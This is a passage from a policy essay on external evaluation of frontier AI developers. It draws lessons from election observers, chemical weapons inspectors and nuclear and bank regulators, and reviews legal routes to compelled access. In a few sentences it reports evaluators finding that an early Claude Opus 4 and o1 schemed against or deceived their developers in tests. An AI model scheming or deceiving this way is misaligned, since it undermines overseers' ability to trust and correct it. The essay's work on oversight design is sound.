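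A public list of this kind does a company little harm. It would be more useful if the evaluator also stated which conclusion each missing item supported and how much that conclusion would change without it. For the study of four developers in early 2026, METR was able to state that, except where its report noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers of the November assessment also got an answer on this point, though a much worse one.

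Companies can avoid such a list by leaving evidence out from the start. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that it only summarised. It contained no specific redactions for METR to comment on, and METR did not review whether leaving out the evidence was appropriate. A fair list would have to include important evidence that the company never put in the report.

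### Redactions that expire

A contract could give every redaction an end date, after which the evaluator may publish the text unless the company shows that doing so would still cause harm. Security researchers similarly tend to give a software maker about 90 days to fix a fault before they describe it in public. The New Jersey judge also delayed the Princeton team's report on voting machines for a few weeks rather than keeping it secret permanently.

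Delaying publication works for commercial secrets, which lose value as rivals make the same discoveries, but not for a weapon recipe, which stays dangerous, or a customer's medical history. Evidence about risk also becomes less useful with time. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its earlier rate, six months of delay now covers as much progress as a year did before. Readers could then learn whether METR had judged the evidence well, but too late to do much about the models it evaluated.

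Election observation missions report twice, which suggests a way to limit the damage from redactions. An evaluator could immediately publish its verdict and a list of redactions, then issue a final report on a fixed date with everything that no longer needed protection. The company would know from the start that outsiders would eventually check its reasons for secrecy.

### A full version for someone who can keep it secret

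Anthropic could also give the unredacted report to people who would not publish it. Its own board is the easiest choice, since under the White House Accord a board committee should already receive the external evaluator's findings. Directors who had read the full evidence could not later claim they didn't know about it. But the board represents the company, so its approval would not give the public an independent check.

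In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) would have preferred fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the report at all. He suggested that the US Congress subpoena the full version. A committee of the British parliament asked for it, but Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in a letter entitled *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026). White wrote that the missing information was too sensitive to give to the committee, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

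The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied by letter the same day (Byrne, 2026). He asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December, and argued that a reason not to publish information is not a reason to withhold it from a committee that would keep it confidential. This seems right as far as it goes, because the danger White explained was that of informing rivals, and the committee is not one.

Anthropic could reasonably worry about leaks, since every additional reader adds some risk. The committee would also need help judging technical evidence that METR's own specialists found hard to interpret, much as Kenya's Supreme Court needed its two computing lecturers. The UK's AI Security Institute already works with Anthropic and has more suitable staff. Its experts could read the full report and state publicly whether METR's conclusions followed from the evidence. The public would still have to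 take the matter on trust, but would no longer depend on METR alone.

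## What observation changes: fraud, displacement and company conduct

Observers tend to visit polling stations that are easy to reach or where they expect trouble. These stations would differ from the rest even without observers, so simply comparing the two groups is a poor way to learn what the observers changed. In the best studies, researchers send observers to randomly chosen stations or find an election in which the choice was close to random.

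### International observers in Armenia and Indonesia

ODIHR had 233 observers in Armenia for the first round of the presidential election on 19 February 2003. Its staff, who knew little about the polling stations except their location, gave each team a separate list of stations, picked arbitrarily from the full register to cover the whole country. Hyde (2007), in *The Observer Effect in International Politics*, treated this as a natural experiment, in which circumstances happen to produce something close to a random trial. She compared the official results at stations that observers visited with those at the others.

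In the first round in February, President Robert Kocharian, whose side was responsible for most of the fraud, averaged about 54 per cent of the vote at stations without observers and 48 per cent at stations with them. In the runoff on 5 March, the gap was about two points. He still received about four points less in March at stations that observers had visited only in February than at stations they had never visited, perhaps because officials expected the observers to return. Kocharian had finished the first round half a point short of an outright win, so the observers may have forced the runoff, though he won it.

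The lists were not perfectly random. Observers reached 70 per cent of the stations in the capital but only 28 per cent in one rural region, and Kocharian may already have been less popular where they went. That explanation for the six-point gap is less likely because the gap stayed the same when Hyde allowed for whether a station was urban.

A candidate's vote share is also an indirect measure of fraud. Hyde arranged for the Carter Center to assign its observers at random in Indonesia's 2004 presidential runoff, where few people expected cheating. The incumbent, Megawati Sukarnoputri, did better at the stations observers visited, possibly because officials there followed the rules more carefully. In Armenia there was also direct evidence of fraud. ODIHR's observers reported significant irregularities, including ballot-box stuffing, at more than a tenth of the stations they visited, so their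 presence did not stop all of it.

### Citizen observers in Russia

International observers may visit ten to twenty polling stations in a day, while a citizen group with enough volunteers can keep someone at one station. For Russia's parliamentary election of 4 December 2011, the economist Ruben Enikolopov and his colleagues worked with Citizen Observer, a group that sent volunteers to 156 randomly chosen stations out of 3,164 in Moscow. According to Princeton University's *Field experiment finds significant electoral fraud in Moscow*, the organisers kept the locations secret from both officials and volunteers until the last possible moment.

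According to their abstract, quoted by the blog Election Updates, the researchers estimated that the ruling party, United Russia, won at least 11 percentage points less in Moscow than the official count showed, or about 36 per cent instead of 47. The true gap could be larger, because some officials may have cheated even with volunteers present.

Buzin, Brondum and Robertson (2016), in *Election observer effects*, randomly assigned 768 observers to polling stations in 21 Russian cities during the same election, but found only small effects on turnout and on the ruling party's vote. Moscow may have been unusual, or officials elsewhere may have cheated at stages that polling-station observers could not affect. Either way, the Moscow figure is a poor guide to what observers would achieve in another city.

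### Ghana and the movement of fraud

Comparing watched stations with unwatched ones can exaggerate what observers achieve if the cheating moves. In an invented example, a party would add 100 false votes at every station if nobody watched. Observers at half the stations cut this to 60 at each, but the party moves 20 of the 40 votes it loses at each watched station to an unwatched one, which then has 120. Watched stations now have 60 fewer false votes than unwatched ones, although the observers have prevented only 20 for each station they watched.

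Ichino and Schündeln's *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?* tested for such movement during Ghana's 2008 voter registration. Parties that plan to stuff ballot boxes need extra names on the register, or the turnout will look impossible. Ghana's election commission expected 800,000 new voters that year and registered nearly two million, though some had lost their cards and registered again by mistake.

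The researchers worked with the Coalition of Domestic Election Observers (CODEO), a citizen group. They randomly chose 13 of 39 constituencies to receive observers, then randomly chose about a quarter of the electoral areas within each for the observers to visit. They could use the remaining areas in those constituencies to check whether party agents were driving supporters to nearby registration centres that had no observers. Registration grew by an average of 26 per cent between 2004 and 2008. The table shows how much less it grew in the constituencies with observers.

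| Electoral area | Growth compared with constituencies without observers |
|---|---|
| Observers there, and nowhere else within 5 km | −7.6 points |
| Observers there, and in one other area within 5 km | −5.9 points |
| No observers there or within 5 km | −4.1 points |
| No observers there, but in one area within 5 km | −1.4 points |

Registration grew by 2.7 points more in unwatched areas with a watched neighbour than in those without one, as would be expected if agents moved some registrations there. But it grew slightly less in these areas than in constituencies without observers, so the observers seem to have prevented some cheating rather than only moving it. Ichino and Schündeln estimate that observers prevented 4,600 registrations in the 13 constituencies. The evidence for a constituency-wide effect is fairly weak, because chance would produce a result at least that large about 9 per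 cent of the time if there were no effect.

When the researchers left neighbouring areas out of the calculation, they could not detect any effect of observers. They also could not tell which registrations were false. Officials asked for identification about equally often with observers (60 per cent) and without them (56 per cent), which suggests that observers did not reduce registrations by making officials stricter.

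In Ghana's 2012 election, another team randomly assigned 1,000 of CODEO's 4,000 observers, covering 30, 50 or 80 per cent of the polling stations in each constituency. The team looked for ballot boxes with more ballots than people who had voted, and stations with more voters than names on the register. The researchers could measure fraud in the same way at stations without observers because nobody had to witness it.

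In *Election Observers and Fraud in Ghana*, a summary of the experiment, Golden, Kramon and colleagues report that polling stations with observers were about 60 per cent less likely to show fraud. Relatively little fraud moved to other stations overall, but a great deal did in party strongholds, probably because local activists had the contacts to arrange it. In competitive constituencies, fraud fell even at stations without observers. The full study, led by Joseph Asunka, found that observers also reduced violence at the stations they watched, but that party activists in competitive areas moved it to other stations.

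### When governments change their methods

Cheating can also move to another part of political life. After observers criticised earlier Armenian elections, Kocharian's government encouraged biased media coverage and pressed public employees to campaign for it. Pro-government parties won the 2007 parliamentary election, and the observers judged it acceptable.

The political scientists Alberto Simpser and Daniela Donno looked for the same pattern in 944 elections from 1990 to 2007. They found that high-quality monitoring was "robustly associated" with later declines in the rule of law, administrative performance and media freedom, as The Wilson Quarterly's *Obsolete Observers?* reports. They argue that a government that cannot safely stuff ballot boxes will use courts, officials and broadcasters to weaken its opponents before the vote. If so, a mission could reduce fraud on election day but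 leave the country worse governed.

The association could have other causes, because countries that receive observers differ from those that do not. Honest governments tend to invite observers, which makes observation look more effective than it is. But ODIHR sends its largest missions where people distrust the authorities, which makes observation look less effective. Hyde found that 75 per cent of the elections that removed a ruling leader or party between 1990 and 2006 had international observers. Governments may have been more likely to invite observers to close contests, so this doesn't show that observers helped the opposition.

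Judith Kelley's *Monitoring Democracy* (2012) concludes that observers sometimes improve elections, but that some countries have hosted them repeatedly without lasting improvement. *Improving Electoral Integrity with Information and Communications Technology* suggests that cross-country studies are less favourable to observation than experiments are, partly because ordinary missions do not send observers to randomly chosen polling stations or measure their own effects.

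The two kinds of study also measure different effects. An experiment compares polling stations within one country on one day, so differences between governments cannot distort it, but it cannot detect a government taking over a television station two years later. Observers may well reduce fraud inside polling stations and encourage subtler methods elsewhere. Long-term observers can notice some of these methods, as ODIHR's did in Armenia in 2026.

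### After a critical report

Large protests followed critical observer reports in Georgia in 2003, Ukraine in 2004 and Kyrgyzstan in 2005, and in all three the ruling side lost power. These cases are famous but not typical. According to *Blaming the Refs*, a draft study of how governments attack observers, earlier research finds that critical reports shape what citizens believe and inform decisions about foreign aid, but only occasionally contribute to a leader's removal. Accused governments often question the observers' motives and point to praise from friendlier missions, a tactic that works well, judging by Morrison and colleagues' evidence on protest.

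Observers' criticism may also do harm. Inken von Borzyskowski's 2019 study of sub-Saharan Africa, listed in PoliSciData's *Election Watchers' Criticisms Can Fuel Post-Election Violence in Africa*, links condemnation by observers to violence after the vote. But observers condemn the worst elections, where the losers already have the most reason to be angry, so it is hard to separate the report's effect from the fraud's.

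Sanctions raise the same difficulty. After ODIHR criticised Belarus's presidential election of December 2010, the European Union banned President Alexander Lukashenko and many officials from travelling to its member states and froze their assets. The EU was responding to a violent crackdown on protesters as well as to the fraud, and might have acted without ODIHR's report.

Missions also hope that governments will carry out their recommendations, but there seems to be no worldwide count of how often they do. ODIHR's figures for Moldova are among the clearest available. By 2025 the country had fully implemented only about a fifth of the recommendations on which ODIHR reported any progress, even though its bid to join the European Union gave it an unusually strong reason to comply. Belarus has presumably implemented a much smaller share.

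### How AI companies have responded to findings

The AI evidence begins after the evaluator has found something. Researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center collected reports on frontier models by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations, and then looked for public signs that the companies had acted on them. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, which Stephen Casper and three co-authors published in November 2026, gives these figures:

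| What the researchers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Evaluation reports, March 2023 to August 2026 | 449 |
| Distinct findings in those reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings that might be a safety hazard under developers' own frameworks | 211 |
| Findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant findings with a specific, proportionate and documented response | 25 |

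To be counted as responding to a finding, a company had to make a specific change, such as altering the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access. It also had to describe the change publicly and credit the finding. By that standard, companies did not respond to 86 per cent of the significant findings. Governments and other policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

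The study measures how often outsiders can see a company respond to findings, which is important because a developer's promise to act on findings is worth little if nobody can check it. It does not show that companies ignored 86 per cent of the findings. A company might fix a fault quietly to avoid embarrassment, or replace the model before the report comes out. If it fixes a problem during private testing, the evaluator may never publish an adverse finding. Conversely, a company that publicly credits an evaluator may already have been planning the change.

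Some company responses to evaluators' findings are well documented. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two faults in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer session the agent was using. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. The faults were specific and engineers could repair them without delaying anything else, which probably made it easy for the company to respond.

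The effects of findings about a model's general behaviour are harder to trace. Apollo Research tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, found that it schemed and deceived unusually often, and advised against deploying it, even internally. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version in May 2025. According to the system card, the technical report released with the model, Anthropic's own staff had also found serious problems in early versions. Apollo's advice may have strengthened the case for changes that Anthropic would have made anyway.

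Before OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, Apollo found that the model sometimes schemed against its developers in tests. OpenAI published the finding with the model but did not describe any change it had made as a result. The release was defensible, because Apollo thought o1 was too weak as an agent for such scheming to cause a catastrophe. The evaluation mainly informed the public about a decision OpenAI had made.

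Developers' safety frameworks set out what a company will do as its models become more dangerous, so they could make the effect of an evaluation easier to see. If a company committed to stopping a release after a certain test result, outsiders could check whether it did. But *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an assessment of 12 developers, found the commitments too vague for readers to predict companies' decisions or tell whether they had kept their word. The median score was about 18 per cent. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reported that five leading developers had since published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and a clear statement of who makes the decision.

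### If outsiders watch only the release

Evaluators have usually concentrated on models that are about to go on sale. An earlier comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, shows that the timing of outside tests varied between developers in 2025. OpenAI gave evaluators early versions of GPT-5, but the tests finished after the company had begun using the model widely in-house. xAI said that outside tests of Grok 4 ended before broad internal use, though it did not name the testers. The Chinese developer Z.ai gave a similar answer for GLM-4.6. The comparison found no mention of outside testing for models from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

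Tests that finish after a model is in wide internal use can still affect its public release, but they come too late to prevent an accident inside the company. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident as a problem that tests of the final version could not have caught. OpenAI had its own reasons to run a research model internally, so the incident does not show that testing at release had pushed the risk to an earlier stage.

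Such a push is plausible, though. If only a public release triggers an outside evaluation, a company can delay the evaluation by keeping its best model for its own staff. The model can then help with research for months while customers use a weaker one that has passed its tests. Lost revenue limits how long the company will wait, much as distance seems to have limited how far Ghana's party agents moved registrations. As models become more useful for research, the company loses less by keeping them internal and has more reason to do so.

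Risk could also move to subjects that evaluators don't test. A developer that expects questions about biological weapons and hacking may put its best safety staff on those and neglect how its agents handle internal passwords. Or it could train a model to do well on familiar tests without making it safer in other situations. This would resemble the shift from ballot stuffing to biased television coverage. If only some companies admit evaluators, customers or researchers who find the evaluation process slow may go to a company that admits none. No published study appears to have measured any of these effects in AI companies.

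The Ghanaian results suggest that evaluators should cover neighbouring stages of development together. If they watch training, internal use and release, it is harder for a company to avoid them by changing a model's status. OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research covers training, evaluation and internal use, which makes it better in this respect than a test of the finished model. But risky work could still shift to the months after the pilot ends.

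### A study that could measure the effect

Too few frontier developers exist for a useful experiment that gives evaluators to some companies and not to others, but researchers could run one inside a single company. Suppose a developer has several hundred internal projects in which AI agents work with little supervision. Evaluators could pick some at random for close review, while the others kept the company's normal monitoring. Project managers would not learn in advance which projects the evaluators had chosen, as in the Moscow experiment.

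The researchers would need an outcome they could measure equally well in both groups, like the Ghana team's comparison of ballots with voters. They might use automatic records of agents running with monitoring switched off, or of staff granting exceptions to safety rules. Evaluators' incident reports would be a poor measure, because evaluators would find more incidents in the projects they watched even if those projects were safer.

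To detect displacement, the researchers could review 30 per cent of the projects in some departments and 80 per cent in others. If safety violations rose in the unreviewed projects of heavily reviewed departments, staff would probably be moving risky work into them. If violations fell there too, the reviews would be deterring violations beyond the projects reviewed. Comparing reviewed and unreviewed projects within one department would not be enough, because staff talk to one another. The result would apply only to that company, and a company willing to run the experiment is probably more careful than most.

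An experiment of this kind would not show whether evaluations change major decisions, such as whether to release a model, because those are too rare. Instead, a company could write down its intended decision before seeing the evaluator's findings and give a sealed copy to an outsider, who would publish it after the release alongside what the company did. The company might write a bolder plan than it really had so that it could later appear to have listened, but if the findings never changed anything, that would be difficult to hide over a dozen releases.

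## A company instead of a state: the legal basis for compelled access

Russia could decline to invite ODIHR in 2024 because no higher authority can order a sovereign state to open its polling stations. OpenAI can refuse an evaluator because it owns its offices, computers and models, and outsiders need its permission to access them. Legislatures often override such property rights, for example by requiring restaurants to admit health inspectors. A law could therefore give AI evaluators a right of access that the developer cannot withdraw, which no international election mission has.

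### Rivals, shareholders and the missing election day

Unlike a government that admits election observers, an AI developer that admits evaluators risks leaking methods that its rivals would pay a great deal for, and it can't undo a leak. Its directors also answer to shareholders, who may ask why the company let in outsiders when its competitors did not. A law that binds every developer would remove that complaint. The law would also have to stop evaluators from trading in AI shares, since they may learn things investors don't know, such as that a big training run has failed.

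Unlike a country, a company can try to avoid observers by moving its headquarters or training its models abroad. Moving is less effective if the company still wants to sell in the place it left. The European Union's AI Act, for example, covers anyone who puts a model on the European market, wherever they trained it. But a law tied to sales would not cover a model that a company used only internally in another country.

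Election observers also know in advance when to arrive. A law could give AI evaluators similar warning by requiring notice before any training run above a certain size. Other important decisions, such as giving AI agents access to more of the company's systems, don't follow a schedule, so evaluators would need to be able to come at any time.

The Declaration of Principles rests on citizens' right to choose their government. Observers can avoid interfering because voters, courts and opposition parties may act on a critical report. People an AI model might harm have no vote on its release, and many will never be customers of the company that built it. The case for admitting evaluators is therefore closer to the case for inspecting chemical plants, which rests on public safety. Like those inspections, evaluation needs an authority that can act on the findings.

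### When inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable government searches of businesses as well as homes. In 1975 a federal workplace safety inspector asked to inspect Barlow's, an electrical and plumbing firm in Idaho. The owner refused because the inspector had no warrant. Congress had authorised such inspections without one, but in *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978) the Supreme Court sided with the owner.

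The Court also made the warrant easy to get. The agency could show a judge that it had picked Barlow's under a neutral plan, such as one that spread inspections across industries by number of workers, and did not need evidence that the firm had broken any rule. Congress could use the same approach for AI and send evaluators to a developer after every training run above a set size, without any suspicion of wrongdoing. But a warrant normally covers a particular search, so it is a poor basis for keeping an evaluator on site for years.

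Some businesses fall under an exception. In *New York v. Burger* (1987) police officers had searched a Brooklyn junkyard without a warrant, under a state law on dismantling vehicles, and found stolen cars. The Court upheld the search because junkyards were "closely regulated". It set three conditions for such searches:

- The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the business.
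- Inspections without a warrant must be necessary for the regulation to work.
- The law must limit when, where and what inspectors may search, so that it protects the owner roughly as well as a warrant would.

A law on AI evaluators could probably meet these conditions. Preventing a catastrophe is a substantial interest, and a company could delete an agent's logs while inspectors sought a warrant. It is less clear that AI development counts as a closely regulated business. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court said it had recognised only four such industries: liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards. It refused to add hotels, partly because running one does not pose "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare".

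Frontier AI is easier to describe as dangerous than a hotel is, but the Court also considers how heavily the government has regulated an industry in the past. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, a model bill published on 4 December 2026, notes that no federal law requires developers to evaluate an AI model's risks before release. Lawmakers would therefore be unwise to rely on the exception.

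The *Patel* decision also suggests a safer design. Los Angeles had required hotel operators to show police their guest registers on demand or risk jail. The Court struck the rule down because hotels had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand first. It accepted that officers who suspected tampering could guard the register until the hearing. Under a similar law for AI, an evaluator would demand the records, and the company would have perhaps two days to object to a judge and would have to preserve everything in the meantime. The deadline should be short because a party can gain a lot by handing over evidence late, as Kenya's electoral commission showed in 2017.

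Using private evaluators would not avoid these limits. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Court applied the Fourth Amendment to drug and alcohol tests that private railways carried out under federal rules. METR's staff would probably count as acting for the government if a law required a company to admit them, although they do not when the company invites them.

Stationing an evaluator permanently at a company also raises a question about property rights. California used to let union organisers onto farms for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this was a taking of the farmers' property, for which the state had to pay. A rule that gave METR an office at OpenAI would look uncomfortably similar. But the Court said that ordinary health and safety inspections would generally not be takings,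 and that a government may require access as a condition of a permit if the access is related and proportionate to the risk. A licence to develop or release frontier models is therefore probably the firmest legal basis for embedded evaluators in the United States, because the company would accept their presence as a condition of the licence.

### Trade secrets as property

Pesticide makers must give the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data before they can sell a product. Monsanto objected when the agency wanted to use the company's data to assess competitors' products and to disclose some of it to the public. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court agreed that a trade secret can be property, so the government may owe compensation for revealing it.

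The result depended on the law in force when Monsanto submitted each set of data. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the law guaranteed confidentiality for data that companies marked as secret, so disclosing that data could be a taking. After that, the law specified how the agency could use and disclose companies' data. Monsanto had no claim over data it submitted under those terms, because it had accepted them in return for permission to sell.

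For AI, this favours a law that states from the start what evaluators may see, whom they may tell and which findings they may publish. Promising complete secrecy would be risky, because a later Congress could not easily break the promise without compensating developers. Courts usually remedy a taking by awarding money rather than by keeping inspectors out, which helps evaluators, although a court might award an enormous sum for a leading developer's training methods.

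The *Monsanto* reasoning is less helpful for models that a company uses only internally, because the company gets no permission to sell in exchange for its secrets. The Supreme Court also read *Monsanto* more narrowly in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), where it refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which the government could demand part of the crop. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have let the state publish tobacco companies' ingredient lists.

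All these cases make compelled publication legally riskier than compelled access. Publishing a training method destroys the trade secret, but letting an evaluator read about it in confidence does not. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to leak trade secrets. It does not generally cover private evaluators, so a bill that relied on them would need its own penalty for leaks.

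### How chemical weapons inspectors enter private plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with a similar conflict between inspection and commercial secrecy. Many chemicals that could be used in weapons are also used in pesticides, inks and plastics, so inspectors have to enter ordinary private factories. Governments signed the treaty, not companies, so each government has to pass laws that make its own companies comply.

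The process starts when companies declare to their government which listed chemicals they make or use above certain amounts. The government passes these declarations on to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which decides which plants to visit and sends its own inspectors. The OPCW gives governments its list of inspectors beforehand, and they can reject names from it. Once a government has received notice of an inspection, it can no longer object to anyone on the team, so it cannot remove the strictest inspector after learning who is coming.

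The notice and the length of the inspection depend on the chemicals. A plant that handles Schedule 2 chemicals, which pose a significant risk and have limited industrial uses, gets at least 48 hours' notice and an inspection of up to 96 hours. A plant that produces Schedule 3 chemicals, which industry makes in large quantities, gets at least 120 hours' notice and an inspection of up to 24 hours.

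When the team arrives, the plant's staff explain the site and its safety rules. The inspectors and their hosts then agree on what the team will see, and government officials escort the team. The inspectors check that the plant's declaration is accurate and that nobody is making the most dangerous kind of chemicals there. They can examine equipment and records, interview staff and, where the rules for that type of plant allow it, take samples.

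The Convention's fullest rules on protecting secrets apply to challenge inspections, which any member can request at any site in another member's territory, declared or not. The inspected state cannot refuse the inspection, but it can negotiate over access, a process called managed access. The state may remove sensitive papers from offices, shroud equipment and log off computers. It can limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain listed chemicals or their breakdown products, so that inspectors learn nothing else about the plant's recipe. If a building is too sensitive for a full tour, the state can ask inspectors to pick a certain number of rooms at random.

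A state that holds something back must make "every reasonable effort" to settle the inspectors' concern another way. For example, a company that covers a reactor's control panel to protect valuable settings might let inspectors test the waste pipe instead. The test would show whether the reactor had made a nerve agent without revealing how the company runs it.

OPCW staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the organisation. The OPCW can discipline anyone who leaks, and in serious cases its head can waive that person's immunity from prosecution. The inspectors' report goes to the inspected state and the OPCW, not to the public. This confidentiality probably makes deep access easier for companies to accept, but outsiders have to trust the OPCW, whereas they can read ODIHR's findings for themselves.

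The United States adapted all this to the Fourth Amendment in a 1998 law. If a company refuses a routine inspection, officials get an administrative warrant like the one in the Barlow's case. A challenge inspection requires a criminal search warrant, for which a judge must find probable cause. The law set a penalty of up to $25,000 a day for refusing entry. It also lets companies sue the US government if inspectors take their trade secrets. Congress barred inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad, which protects companies but makes independent analysis harder.

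Two of the Convention's rules would improve the current AI arrangements. The first is the duty to offer another form of proof. In November, Anthropic could redact most of METR's best evidence without giving readers a substitute. Under such a duty, Anthropic might have had to let an agreed outside expert check each hidden measure and state publicly whether it supported METR's conclusion. The second rule lets inspectors select at random what they examine. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts that METR's investigators saw after the Hugging Face attack. Under a managed-access rule, the investigators could have drawn their own random sample.

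Challenge inspections would be harder to copy. The inspected state can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site. Chemicals tend to leave traces for longer than that, but a company could alter computer records in minutes. No member requested a challenge inspection in the Convention's first 25 years, probably because accusing another government is politically risky. Evaluators also often disagree about what a model's behaviour means, whereas a laboratory can report whether a nerve agent is present.

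### Bank examiners and resident nuclear inspectors

People who propose outside oversight of AI companies more often cite domestic regulators. For example, the policy writer Dean Ball has likened private verification of AI to bank supervision, according to AI Frontiers. The table compares who controls each kind of outsider.

| Outsiders | Who appoints them | Who pays | Who can order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
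| Election observers | Their own organisation, with the host's accreditation | The organisation's funders | Only the host's own authorities |
| Chemical weapons inspectors | The OPCW | The OPCW's member states | The inspected state's government |
| US bank examiners | A government agency | Mostly banks, through compulsory fees | The agency |
| US resident nuclear inspectors | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Mostly plant owners, through compulsory fees | The Commission |
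| Embedded AI evaluators in late 2026 | Their own organisation, if the developer invites it | Varies (METR relies on donations) | The developer |

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, has long kept teams of examiners at the largest ones. The examiners can see almost any record. If they find something dangerous, the agency can fine the bank, remove its executives or order it to stop. The agency keeps its examination reports and ratings secret, and even the bank may not publish them.

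The Nuclear Regulatory Commission usually has at least two resident inspectors at each power plant site. Its rules entitle them to "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", which is close to what Amodei and Altman promised evaluators in September. The plant must give them free office space, and plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. A resident inspector who finds a serious problem reports it to the Commission, which can suspend a licence. In March 1987 the Commission ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Most of its inspection reports are public, apart from security matters, so inspectors can have employee-level access and still report publicly.

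Banks and nuclear plants pay for their own inspections, but this does less damage than when an AI developer pays an evaluator, because they cannot hire a different inspector. Where companies could choose their supervisor, the conflict of interest returned. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched its federal supervisor to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency and depended on fees from the firms it supervised. Congress abolished that office after the financial crisis.

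Neither system catches everything. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, and the Federal Reserve's own review concluded that its supervisors had not pushed the bank hard enough to fix them. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel over a period of years when resident inspectors were on site.

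### What the European Union can demand

Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission's AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It may do this when a developer's documents are not enough to check whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a serious risk across the Union. It can demand access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A company that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also have a model restricted or withdrawn from the market. Under the Act, the Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026.

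These powers are the closest current law comes to guaranteed access, because the Commission chooses the experts and the developer cannot veto them. But they are meant for particular investigations, and Article 92 does not give experts a permanent place inside a company. The Act also excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. A developer could argue that this exclusion prevents the AI Office from examining a model that the developer uses only to help its own researchers.

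The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers evaluations that are more routine. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to have independent external evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to testing the models themselves. The Code makes exceptions for a model similar to one already shown to be safe, and for a developer that searches early and can't find a qualified evaluator. Signing is voluntary, and developers choose their own evaluators. A developer that doesn't follow the Code faces no separate penalty but must show the Commission in another way that it complies with the Act.

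### The executive order and government by telephone

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would let the US government examine leading models up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licence, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, describes a licensing system in practice. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI then limited its initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

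A developer that refuses access therefore breaks no clear rule but takes a risk it cannot easily estimate. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* calls this "ad hoc governance" and recommends mandatory vetting instead. Third Way also notes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's testing body, has a budget of $15 million, too little to assess models systematically.

Leicht would use the same informal pressure to get evaluators in. He proposes that the White House tell companies it wants evaluators to have access, and call them when it wants an incident investigated. He doubts that OpenAI and Anthropic would risk their share sales by suing. He finds the method objectionable and would prefer a law, but when he wrote in September he did not expect Congress to pass one in time. Informal pressure would be quick and might well work, but the White House could end the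 evaluators' access just as informally, and it might never press a company that has friends there.

The White House has since obtained a more modest commitment. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that the companies behind the Accord have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. The Accord is still nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

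### Three bills in Congress

In a letter published in September by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, a coalition of organisations told Senate leaders that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026). That month, Senator Adam Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions so far, and argued that only legislation could require every company to accept them (Schiff, 2026).

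By early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals, none of them law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who would evaluate the models.

| Proposal | Who gets in | Access to what | Cost of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the company | Models, before internal or external use | Civil penalties, and the government could block the model |
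| MONITOR Act | Licensed private verifiers | Advanced models that need approval before release | Presumably no approval |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | A licensed private verifier that the developer retains | Unredacted materials, records and assessments, at any time | Up to $1 million per violation per day |

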